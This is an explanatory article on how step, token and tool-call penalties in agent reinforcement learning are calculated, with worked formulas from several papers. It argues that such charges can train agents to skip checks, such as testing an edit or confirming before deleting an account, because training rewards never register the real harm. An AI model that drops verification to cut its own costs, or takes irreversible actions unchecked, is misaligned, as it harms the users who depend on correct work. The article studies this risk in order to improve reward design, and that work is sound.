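# Step, token and tool-call penalties in agent reinforcement learning, and the checks they discourage

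## What is an agent charged for during training, and what counts as a check?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can open files, run commands, and look up or change records, and it reads each result before choosing its next step. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a scoring program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

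Many developers also subtract something from the reward for the effort an attempt took, measured in steps, tokens, tool calls or time. This subtraction, called a charge or penalty, is meant to train an agent that works quickly and uses few resources. But an agent spends some of its effort checking whether it is about to make a mistake or has just made one, and the charge applies to that effort too.

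### A bug fix, step by step

An agent might be asked to fix a billing program that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. It reads the file that contains the rounding function, reads a second file that uses the function, edits the first file, runs the project's tests, and reports that it has finished.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the task, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a short piece of text, and produces more tokens in reply. The reply contains either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result (the tool output) to the prompt, and queries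 the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final message.

One pass through the loop is a step, though many papers call it a "turn". The bug fix above takes five steps and four tool calls, since the last step contains only the closing message. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a commercial coding agent, a single action may contain several tool calls, so an agent could read both files in one step instead of two. A rollout is the complete attempt, from the task to the closing message.

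Tokens are harder to count than steps, because each step sends the whole history through the model again. Suppose the opening prompt has 1,000 tokens, the two files have 3,000 and 2,000, the edit returns 100, the test log has 900, and the model writes 200 tokens at every step. By the fifth step, the prompt is 7,800 tokens long. Over the whole rollout, the model has written 1,000 tokens and taken in 26,100. If the agent had skipped the second file, the model would have taken in 15,300. Reading that 2,000-token file therefore adds 10,800 tokens of input, because it takes an extra step and the file stays in the prompt for the rest of the job. Bolin explains that providers can use caching to reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which keeps the computation needed to run the model roughly proportional to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

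### How a group of rollouts becomes a training signal

When the agent has finished, the training system runs its own tests on the repaired program. A common rule gives the rollout a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the task was solved at the end. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, use this rule to train Xiaomi's MiMo models on coding tasks. The agent gets no direct reward for running tests itself, so a test run raises its reward only if it turns a rollout that would have failed into one that passes.

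A bare 1 or 0 does not say whether the attempt was better or worse than the agent's usual. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, answers that by comparison. The system samples several rollouts of the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage. If four agents attempt the billing bug and three succeed, the mean reward is 0.75, each success has an advantage of +0.25, and the failure has −0.75. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in the successful rollouts more likely and those it wrote in the failed rollout less likely.

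The original version, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes and criticises, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dong and colleagues and Cursor both omit this step. Whether to include it matters a good deal once the reward contains a penalty.

The method gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful rollout contains one file read that prevented a mistake and another that served no purpose, training encourages both equally, and only comparison across many rollouts can separate them. On easy tasks, all four rollouts may pass, in which case every advantage is zero and the outcome provides no training signal. Dong and colleagues drop such groups from training. In a system that keeps them and adds a penalty, only the penalty distinguishes the rollouts.

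### Why developers charge for effort

The plainest reason for these penalties is the computing bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that agentic coding used about a thousand times as many tokens as answering a question about code or chatting about it. Input tokens were the main source of the cost, even with caching. Token use could differ up to thirtyfold between runs of the same model on the same problem. When the researchers ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs showed many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

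That is fair evidence that agents waste effort, but weaker evidence that cutting this effort would be harmless. A run may be long because it went wrong early, and the repeated views may be attempts to recover.

Slow rollouts also lengthen training. In the training runs that *ROSE* (2026) profiles, producing rollouts took over 70% of the total time, and processors sat idle while a few slow rollouts finished. GRPO makes the wait worse because the system cannot compute a group's mean reward until every rollout in the group finishes. *Pacemaker* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight, in which one slow rollout delayed the seven finished ones by a factor of 3.2. In measurements for *Libra* (2026), the longest tenth of coding rollouts accounted for more than half of a batch's rollout time.

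Tool calls also take time beyond what the model spends writing. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculate that a delay of 100 milliseconds per action adds 4,167 worker-hours over a million rollouts of 150 actions each. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes for running agents, but the figure is simple multiplication and does not depend on their product.

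Training systems set hard limits on rollouts, and the computation spent on a rollout that reaches one is often wasted. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model, Arbiter, to judge whether programs written for programming contests are correct. They allowed each rollout 30 tool calls and 1,800 seconds. A rollout that ran out of tokens scored zero, and one that ran out of time was dropped from the update, so the model learned nothing from it. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains one agent to write tests and another to repair code, limits the test-writing agent to 60 turns and 900 seconds and also penalizes successful rollouts that are needlessly long.

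Responses tend to grow during training, so limits alone may not be enough. When Deng and colleagues trained without any length control, the median response grew from 22.6k to 29.5k tokens in 50 training steps (a training step is one update of the model, not a step taken by the agent). Over the same period, the share of aborted rollouts rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly all of them due to timeouts. The median number of turns stayed at nine because the model was writing more within each turn, so a penalty on turns would not have reflected the growth.

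Some of this growth may come from the training formula. The original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that a long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker correction per token than a short one, so the model learns to produce long wrong answers. Removing this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, made incorrect responses substantially shorter without a length penalty. A developer who sees responses getting longer would do well to rule out this cause before adding a penalty.

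The last reason for a penalty is the customer's experience, and Cursor penalizes its agent because the time and resources an answer takes are part of what a programmer experiences. The penalty is based on the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, and on the number of tool calls and turns.

### Checks, waste and caution

None of these reasons justifies worse work. *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey of the field by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), counts an agent as efficient only if the quality of its results stays acceptable. So a developer needs some way to tell which effort can be cut, and the difficult cases are mostly checks.

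A check is an action an agent takes to learn whether an assumption or a result is right. In the billing example, the agent opens the second file to check its assumption that no other code depends on the old rounding, and it runs the tests to check the result. Checks come at three points in a job.

**Reading before changing.** An agent that edits a file from memory or a guess about its contents may overwrite something it never saw. Reading the file first is a check against this, and some harnesses enforce it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes one in which an edit to an existing file fails unless the agent has first read the whole file.

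**Testing after changing** covers running a project's tests, writing new ones, or comparing a program's output with a known answer. Deng and colleagues print a rollout in which Arbiter examined a correct contest program. Arbiter compared the program with a slow but reliable method on 100,000 random inputs and found no mismatch. It then built a worst-case input, on which the program ran in 0.088 seconds, and went over the boundary cases. It accepted the program because none of these tests found any errors.

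One check is **confirming before an action that is hard to undo**. For example, an agent about to delete a customer's account looks up the account number again or makes sure that a backup exists. Training is poorly suited to teaching this. Graviet and colleagues explain that a training system has to keep rollouts from contaminating one another, and usually does so by resetting or discarding the environment after each attempt. A wrong deletion then harms nobody, and unless the scoring program tests for it, the agent gets the same reward as if it had been careful.

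In one agent's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, *SWE-Pruner* (2026) attributes 76.1% of the tokens to reading files and directories, 12.1% to running programs and 11.8% to editing. A token penalty that includes tool output therefore falls most heavily on reading. A penalty on elapsed time would fall more heavily on running a slow test suite, and a flat penalty per call would penalize reading ten lines as much as an hour of testing.

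Waste is effort that could not be expected to improve the result, such as repeating a call that has already answered the question. Caution is checking whose expected benefit in real use outweighs the effort, even when a given check finds nothing wrong. Both definitions depend on what the agent could reasonably expect beforehand. Suppose that in one billing program out of twenty, the second file does depend on the old rounding. The agent finds no problem when it reads that file in the other nineteen, but those reads are still caution if sending out wrong invoices once would be worse than making twenty reads. The definition specifies real use because the tests that determine the reward may never exercise the second file. Some checks fall between waste and caution because they might help a little, but not enough to justify the effort. A sensible penalty should remove those too.

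The same tool call can be either a check or waste. Suppose the agent has read the rounding file, the file hasn't changed since, and its text is still in the prompt a few hundred tokens back. Reading it again is waste, because the second copy adds no information and lengthens every later prompt.

If a colleague saves a change to the file between the agent's first read and its edit, reading the file again is a sensible precaution, even though the call, its arguments and its penalty are the same as when the file is unchanged. Without the second read, the agent would be working from an outdated version and might erase the colleague's work. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) guards against this. It records the time of each read, rejects an edit if the file has changed since, and instructs the agent to read the file again.

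The two cases look alike in a log of tool calls. *CORVUS* (2026) reports that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4, or 26%, were duplicates, and gives three usual causes: the earlier text was buried in a long prompt, the file had changed, or the agent was verifying that an edit had gone through. The last two are checks by any reasonable definition. Even rereading buried text may be necessary if the model can no longer make good use of the first copy. Removing apparent surplus can also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which cutting 38.4% of the tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

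## How are step, token and tool-call charges calculated?

Developers penalize the amount of effort because a log of tool calls doesn't show which file reads are checks and which are waste. The published formulas differ in what they count and in how the penalty grows. Depending on the formula, the same test run can leave the reward unchanged, reduce it by 1%, or reduce it to zero.

### Flat charges

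The simplest formula subtracts a fixed amount for every step:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda T$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ is the charge per step. The billing fix described earlier took five steps. With an outcome reward of 1 and a charge of 0.01 per step, the total reward is 0.95. An agent that skips either the second file or the tests gets 0.96 if the fix still passes.

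This form is older than language-model agents. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent gained 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 0.1 at every step, a hundredth of the completion reward, to encourage it to finish levels faster. *VETTA* (2026) uses the same amounts to train language-model agents on a small board with one box.

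In Sokoban this charge hardly affects checking, because the agent sees the whole board at every step without having to take extra steps. A coding agent has to use a step to see anything. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) applies a turn penalty to small models that find relevant code in a repository, so nearly every penalized turn is used to gather information.

Per-step and per-call charges differ when an agent reads several files in one step. If the billing agent opens both files in one step, it incurs one charge under a per-step rule and two under a per-call rule.

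A token charge leaves more to the developer, who has to decide which tokens count. In the billing example, the step that reads the second file adds 200 tokens if only the model's own writing counts, and 2,200 if tool output counts too. It adds 10,800 tokens of input if the developer counts everything the model takes in at every step. For the test run, the figures are 200, 1,100 and 7,800. The charge for the two checks is therefore the same under the first rule, but the charge for the read is twice that for the test under the second.

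Some developers charge only for calls above an allowance. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) subtracts 0.1, from a maximum reward of 1, for each call beyond the number in a reference answer. If the reference contains no confirming lookup, then a lookup counts as excess by definition. Where the reference contains no calls at all, a single call takes the reward from 1 to 0. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is more lenient and lets the agent exceed the reference by some margin:

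$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

$B$ is the number of calls the agent can make without a penalty, and $\alpha$ scales the penalty. If a task's reference has four calls, the agent can make two more without a penalty, enough to read a second file and run the tests, so $B = 6$. A seventh call incurs a penalty of $\alpha/6$.

*RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses. A completed plan earns 1, minus 0.02 for each call to a prediction model after the first 20, with the total penalty capped at 0.3. The 21st to 35th calls therefore lower the reward, and later calls don't lower it further. A penalty-free allowance like this protects a check only if the agent hasn't already used it up on other calls.

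Charges can also depend on elapsed time. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents to maximize the reward rate, a classical objective that divides the expected reward by the expected time spent earning it. This has the same effect as charging the agent for each second at its current reward rate. If an agent earns a reward of 1 every 1,000 seconds, the charge is 0.001 per second, which comes to 0.09 for a 90-second test suite and almost nothing for a file read that returns almost at once. If the agent becomes twice as productive, the charge for the same test suite doubles to 0.18, because the agent could now earn twice as much by spending those 90 seconds on other work.

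### A hard limit on length

A hard limit replaces the gradual charge with a cliff:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } L \le L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the length of the response in tokens. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models on competition mathematics, without tools, and set the limit at 4,000 tokens. A model that solves a problem in 3,500 tokens and uses 400 more to verify the answer keeps its full reward. If the verification takes 600 tokens, the reward is zero, even though the solution was right.

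A response's final length is still uncertain when the model could run a check. The check therefore lowers the expected reward by the chance that it pushes the response over the limit, multiplied by the whole reward. If that chance is one in ten and the whole reward is 1, the expected reward falls by 0.1. If the response is nowhere near the limit, the check doesn't lower the expected reward, and two correct responses of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens receive the same reward.

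A second version of *DLER* makes the limit depend on difficulty. It lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions that the model already answers correctly about half the time or more, and keeps it at 4,000 for the rest. A model that adds a 300-token verification to an 1,800-token solution therefore exceeds the limit and loses the entire reward on an easy question, but is not penalized on a hard one.

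A developer who applied this rule to an agent would have to decide whether tool output counts towards the limit. If it did, reading the two files in the billing example, which total 5,000 tokens, would put the agent over a 4,000-token limit before it had edited anything.

Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of formula matters less than most work on the subject assumes. They trained models with four different length penalties, using the same improved optimization method. Changing the penalty moved the models along one trade-off between accuracy and length, and none of the more elaborate penalties clearly beat the hard limit. This is good evidence about accuracy on mathematics problems but much weaker evidence about checks, since two penalties could produce the same accuracy and average length while heavily penalizing very different checks, especially in an agent whose reads and test runs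 differ so much in size.

### Charges relative to other rollouts

A fixed charge or limit has to suit every task in the training set, from one-line fixes to large refactorings. Several methods avoid this by comparing each rollout with other attempts at the same task.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reward a response to a mathematics problem as follows:

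$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{L - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct responses to the same problem, so $z$ measures how long a response is relative to them. The function $\sigma$ maps $z$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which must be below 1, sets the maximum length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) still uses this formula as one of its comparison methods.

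With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct response of average length receives a reward of 0.9. Adding a 200-token check lowers that reward by about 0.01 if the standard deviation of response lengths is 1,000 tokens, but by almost 0.10 if it is 50. Arora and Zanette intended part of this effect, because scaling by the spread keeps long solutions to hard problems from losing too much reward. But the penalty for a check therefore depends on how much the other attempts vary in length, which is unrelated to how useful the check is.

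Because of this scaling, shortening a check doesn't reduce its penalty when the check is the only difference between the correct responses. Suppose half of them include it, half don't, and their lengths are otherwise identical. Then $z$ is +1 for every response with the check and −1 for every response without it. The check adds $0.46\alpha$ to the penalty, or 0.09 in this example, whether it takes 20 tokens or 2,000.

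#### The fewest calls that ever worked

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, count tool calls and compare them with the smallest number known to have produced a correct answer. They trained models to answer questions with web search, with at most four calls per question, and to solve mathematics problems by running code, with at most three. Let $m$ be the number of calls in a rollout and $n$ the fewest calls in any successful rollout on that question. For $n$ of at least 1, their reward simplifies to:

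$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

A correct rollout with $m = n$ earns the full reward of 1, and each further call lowers it. When $n$ is zero, because the model once answered correctly without any tool, the formula becomes

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls allowed. In the search setting, one call then brings the reward down to 0.87 and two bring it down to 0.71.

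The penalty for a check depends heavily on how many calls the task needs. One extra call adds a penalty of 0.13 when the minimum is one call, 0.015 when it is four, and 0.003 when it is ten. A confirming search therefore adds a large penalty after a single successful search but almost none at the end of a long investigation.

The minimum also depends on luck. The billing fix can pass its tests after two calls, one to read the first file and one to edit it. If a single rollout succeeds this way, $n$ becomes 2, and the careful four-call rollout falls from 1 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues carry the lowest number forward through training, so one lucky shortcut can lower the reward for careful rollouts from then on. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard comes from the model's own samples and drifts as the model changes.

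The formula is based on Wang and colleagues' definition of the optimal number of calls as the minimum needed for a correct answer. They describe successful rollouts with more calls as ones that "incur unnecessary tool usage". By that standard, a check that finds nothing wrong is always unnecessary, even if there was good reason to run it. The later version of their paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, measures success partly by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. A check that confirms a correct answer can only lower that figure. Discouraging such checks may do little harm for trivia questions, but a missed error is more serious when an agent changes files or customer records.

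Related methods also count calls but use different curves. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) scores tool use as $\exp(-\alpha\,|m-n|)$, so the first unneeded call lowers the score by the same amount whether a task needs one call or forty. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) uses a sine curve that rises towards a fixed limit of four calls, regardless of the minimum number a task needs. The first call adds five times as much to the penalty as the fourth.

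#### Shorter than the average path

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, train an agent that operates a desktop computer. It can click and type as a person would, or call a tool that does the same work in one step, such as changing a whole spreadsheet column. A successful rollout of $s$ steps earns a path-length reward based on the average number of steps in its group, $\bar{s}$:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\bar{s}-s}{\bar{s}} & \text{if } s < \bar{s} \\[2ex] \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{s-\bar{s}}{S_{\max}-\bar{s}}\right) & \text{if } s \ge \bar{s} \end{cases}$$

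$S_{\max}$ is the limit of 30 steps. Hu and colleagues multiply the bonus for short paths by 0.2 before adding it to the rewards for format and accuracy. The effective penalty for a check is the part of this bonus that the agent loses by making it.

When the group averages ten steps, rechecking a changed spreadsheet cell lowers the reward by 0.02 if it lengthens the rollout from nine steps to ten, and by about 0.01 if it lengthens it from ten to eleven. The penalty for a step above the average is larger on longer tasks. With an average of 25 steps, a 26th step lowers the reward by about 0.036, because the reward has only five steps left in which to decay before the limit. Reopening a document to check a long edit can therefore lower the reward more than the same check after a short edit, which is the reverse of the pattern in *OTC*.

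A second term can have a much larger effect. The researchers label each training task according to whether tools are useful for it. On a task labelled as not needing tools, a successful rollout earns an extra 0.4 only if it makes no tool calls. An agent that completes the task by clicking and then confirms the result with one tool call loses the 0.4 and also receives the step penalty. If it confirms by looking at the screen instead, it receives only the step penalties. On tasks where tools are useful, the agent earns the 0.4 with its first tool call, and later calls don't affect it.

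### A charge on long turns

Many of the formulas above produce a single reward for the whole rollout, and the training signal then can't show which step was too expensive. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, apply theirs to individual turns in a software-repair agent. The adjustment for turn $k$ is

$$c_k = \text{clip}\bigl(c_k^{\text{len}} + c_k^{\text{tool}},\, -0.25,\, 0.25\bigr)$$

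The length term $c_k^{\text{len}}$ reaches −0.5 when the agent writes more than 2,048 tokens in the turn, and $c_k^{\text{tool}}$ separately penalizes tool errors. Clipping limits each turn's loss to 0.25, even if both terms apply. The total length penalty for a rollout is also capped and excludes the final turn.

This charge is applied per turn, but it depends on how much the agent writes in that turn. An agent can read a dozen files in a dozen turns without penalty if each request is short, because the text of the files doesn't count as the agent's writing. The same applies to running an existing test suite. But if the agent reasons at length about what could go wrong and then writes a long test file in the same turn, it may incur the full 0.25 penalty. Spreading the same work over three turns may avoid the penalty entirely.

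Ruan and colleagues add the adjustment to the advantage of each token in the turn, instead of subtracting it once from the rollout's reward. Suppose the agent solves a task four times out of five. A success then has an advantage of about +0.2, and a long turn with the full charge ends up at −0.05 before the final rescaling. The rest of the rollout, including the short reads around that turn, keeps its +0.2, so the charge directly discourages only the long turn.

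Where a charge enters the calculation can matter as much as its size. In *CodeGrep* (2026), which trains a code-search agent, scaling the reward by a tool-call penalty caused about three times as much drift in the model's behaviour as scaling the advantage by it.

### Composer 2's curved charge

The formula in Cursor's report on Composer 2 deserves the closest look, since it comes from a commercial coding agent and combines more kinds of effort than the others. The charge is

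$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the rollout's tokens (thinking, tool calls, tool output and final message), its tool calls and its turns. The settings $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve. With $q = 0$, the formula reduces to $C(x) = x$, a flat charge. With a larger $q$, the curve flattens as $x$ grows, and $k$ sets how soon the flattening starts. The price of a little more effort is

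$$C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

which starts at 1 and falls steadily for positive $k$ and $q$.

A single check can raise $x$ in several ways at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool call, a turn and a thousand tokens each count as one unit. In the billing example, the step that reads the second file adds 4.2 units, made up of one for the call, one for the turn and 2.2 for the tokens. The test run, with its shorter output, adds 3.1. A search that returns only 300 tokens of the file adds 2.5. Because tool output counts, reading a long file raises $x$ more than reading a short one, so the agent has a reason to fetch only the lines it expects to need. This keeps $x$ down when the agent guesses correctly, but if it guesses wrong, the lines it left out may be the ones that would have revealed the mistake.

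Cursor says the benefit is that the model learns particularly efficient behaviours, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Under the formula, an agent that requests both billing files in the same turn is charged for two calls and one turn instead of two calls and two turns, and it loses no information. But the agent can't test an edit until it has made the edit, so a test run usually needs its own turn.

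#### Two extra calls on a short task and a long one

Cursor chose a penalty curve that flattens so that the model would be quick on easy requests and think longer on hard ones. It reasoned that users notice each bit of extra effort more on a task that takes a few calls than on one that takes hundreds.

The effect on checking is clearest if $x$ counts only tool calls. Take $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, which are illustrative values and not Cursor's settings. The formula becomes

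$$C(x) = 20\left(\sqrt{1+0.1x} - 1\right)$$

Now add two calls for testing to a task that otherwise takes four calls, and to one that takes a hundred.

| Calls without the tests | Charge without the tests | Charge with two more calls | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.66 | 5.30 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 46.33 | 46.93 | 0.60 |

The ratio between the charges matters more than their absolute size, which a developer can rescale. The charge for the same two calls is 2.7 times as large on the short task, so this form penalizes checks most on short tasks. A flat charge of 1 per call would total 2 on both tasks.

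A sensible argument for this is that short tasks are often easy, so the agent is more likely to get them right the first time and a test is less likely to find anything. A user who asks for a corrected spelling in a comment doesn't want to wait for the full test suite. But a mistake in a short task can still do a lot of damage. Changing one line in the billing program takes only a few calls and could put the wrong total on every invoice. The number of calls measures how much work the agent did, and nothing in $x$ measures how much harm a mistake would do.

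The flattening also reduces the penalty for waste in long rollouts. After a hundred calls, rereading an unchanged file adds the same reduced penalty as running a useful test. If the agent made many of those calls because it was lost, its earlier waste has lowered the penalty for its later waste. The curve therefore penalizes caution less on tasks that need many steps, but it also penalizes an agent less for repeating work without making progress.

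Cursor's announcement *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists effort calibration among the behaviours improved in the next version, but gives no new formula for the penalty.

### What each form counts and what a check costs

The amounts below come from different reward scales, so they show how each form prices a check and don't rank the forms by severity.

| Form | What is counted | What a check costs |
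|---|---|---|
| Flat charge per step, as in *VETTA* | Steps | The same for every step: 0.1, against 10 for finishing |
| Flat charge above an allowance, as in *RetroAgent* | Calls above 20 | Nothing within the allowance, then 0.02 per call until the total reaches 0.3 |
| Reward rate | Elapsed time | In proportion to how long it takes, so a slow test suite costs far more than a file read |
| Hard limit, as in *DLER* | Tokens in the response | Nothing below the limit; the whole reward if it pushes the response over |
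| Group-relative length, from Arora and Zanette | Response tokens, compared with other correct responses | More when the other responses have similar lengths; always less than α |
| Fewest successful calls, from Wang and colleagues | Tool calls, compared with the lowest number known to succeed | For one extra call, 0.13 if the minimum is one and 0.015 if it is four |
| Path length, from Hu and colleagues | Steps, compared with the group average | About 0.01 to 0.02 per step when the average is ten; a further 0.4 for using any tool on a task labelled as not needing one |
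| Charge on long turns, from Ruan and colleagues | Tokens the agent writes in one turn | Nothing for a short request, however long the output; up to 0.25 off the advantage of each token in a long turn |
| Curved charge, from Cursor | Weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, including tool output | More for longer files and logs; in the worked example, two calls cost 1.63 on a four-call task and 0.60 on a hundred-call task |

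## Why can a small charge remove a useful check?

A penalty of 0.01 for a test run can exceed the reward the run saves on average, even if the penalty looks negligible beside the reward for solving the task. The average saving is small for most checks because most checks find nothing wrong.

### A cost for every step

A standard teaching example from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, shows how the best behaviour changes as the penalty for each step grows. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. One exit gives a reward of +1, and another directly below it gives −1. The agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. Each step on any other square carries a fixed penalty, and the chapter gives the best policy for several sizes of that penalty.

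If the penalty per step is below 0.0221, the best policy takes no risks. An agent standing next to the bad exit pushes directly away from it, into a wall, until a sideways slip carries it somewhere safer. In a log of moves, those pushes would look like wasted steps. If the penalty is between 0.0850 and 0.4278, the agent takes the shortest route to the good exit and risks slipping into the bad one. Above 1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one, because the penalties for the extra steps to the good exit would exceed the two-point difference between the exits' rewards.

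A cost of 1.6284 per step is larger than the whole prize, and few developers would set a charge that high, so the lower thresholds are more relevant to training. At the chapter's default cost of 0.04, an agent at the foot of the shortcut does best to go the long way round, which is worth 0.611 from there. The shortcut is worth 0.592, using the chapter's values for the neighbouring squares. Because the difference is so small, raising the cost to 0.085, less than a tenth of the prize, makes the shortcut the better choice.

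### Why a step charge can change which behaviour is best

Some additions to a reward never have this effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add a reward for moving between two states if it equals the difference in their potentials. A potential is a number that the designer assigns to each state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, writes the addition as

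$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\Phi$ is the potential, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions along a route sum to the last potential minus the first. This total is the same for every route with the same start and end.

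Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns a net 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Potentials prevent this by subtracting the 3 points when the bicycle moves away from the goal.

A charge of $\lambda$ per step adds up to $-\lambda T$ over $T$ steps, so the total depends on the route. Ng and colleagues proved that any addition outside the potential form may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the task. If every way of fixing the billing program took five steps, a step charge would lower all their rewards equally and leave their ranking unchanged. A constant charge would also be harmless in a discounted task that never ended, since setting every potential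 to $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ makes the formula equal $-\lambda$ at every step. But a coding task does end, and the agent can end it sooner by skipping a check.

Charging for effort can still make sense. A developer who adds a charge wants to change which behaviour is best, so that the agent stops rereading unchanged files. A potential-based term couldn't do this, because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But the developer needs to know which useful checks the charge will also remove.

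### The break-even charge

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. Decision theorists measure this usefulness by the value of information, which is the expected reward if the agent can use the information minus the expected reward if it has to act without it.

Lecture slides that share the textbook chapter's title, *Making Complex Decisions*, give the example of an oil company choosing among ten blocks. One block holds oil worth 100, and each block costs 10, so buying one at random earns nothing on average. A survey of one block finds oil one time in ten, and the company then buys that block for a profit of 90. The other nine times, it buys one of the remaining blocks, for an average profit of 1.1. The survey therefore raises the average profit from 0 to 10, so the company should pay up to 10 for it.

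The billing agent's case is simpler because it carries on as planned whenever a test finds nothing. The test is therefore useful only when it finds a fault, which is rare.

Suppose that an unchecked edit fails with probability $p$, and that a failure loses a reward of $L$. A perfect check takes $n$ steps and finds every fault, which the agent then repairs at no extra cost. The check saves $pL$ on average and costs $\lambda n$, so it pays only if

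$$\lambda < \frac{pL}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even charge. If one edit in fifty fails ($p = 0.02$), the check takes three steps, and a failure reduces the reward from 1 to 0, the break-even charge is 0.02/3, or about 0.0067 per step. The Sokoban charge described earlier, a hundredth of the completion reward per step, is higher than that, so it would discourage this check.

Multiplying the reward by a factor at each step, rather than subtracting from it, gives nearly the same limit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or first look inside one, which multiplies its eventual reward by a fixed factor below 1. The agent does best to commit once its confidence in a box exceeds that factor. An agent that is 98% sure should look only if it would keep more than 98% of its reward.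 If looking takes three steps, each step can remove at most about 0.67% of the reward.

Real checks miss some faults, and repairs take steps too. If the check catches a fraction $c$ of faults and each repair takes $r$ steps, the condition becomes

$$\lambda < \frac{cpL}{n + cpr}$$

If a test catches 60% of faults and repairs take ten steps, the break-even charge is about 0.0038, a little over half the earlier figure. False alarms would lower it further. But by reading a file, an agent often learns both how to do the job and whether its plan is safe, so the read is worth more than the formula implies.

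The formula also assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but $p$ usually falls as the agent improves. The break-even charge for the perfect three-step check is 0.033 when unchecked edits fail 10% of the time, but only 0.0067 when they fail 2% of the time. With a charge of 0.01, the check would therefore be worth making early in training but not later, even if nobody changed the settings. Some decline in checking is reasonable, since a more reliable agent needs fewer checks, but whether it goes too far depends on $L$.

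### When training understates the harm of a failure

In training, a failed rollout loses a reward of 1. If the same failure costs fifty times as much in real use, because wrong invoices go out to customers, the break-even charge is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 50}{3} \approx 0.33$$

With any charge between 0.0067 and 0.33, the best policy in training is to skip the check, even though the check is worth making in real use. The table lists the lowest failure rate at which the three-step check is worthwhile.

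| Charge per step | If a failure loses 1, as in training | If a failure loses 50, as in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 0.0067 | 2% | 0.04% |
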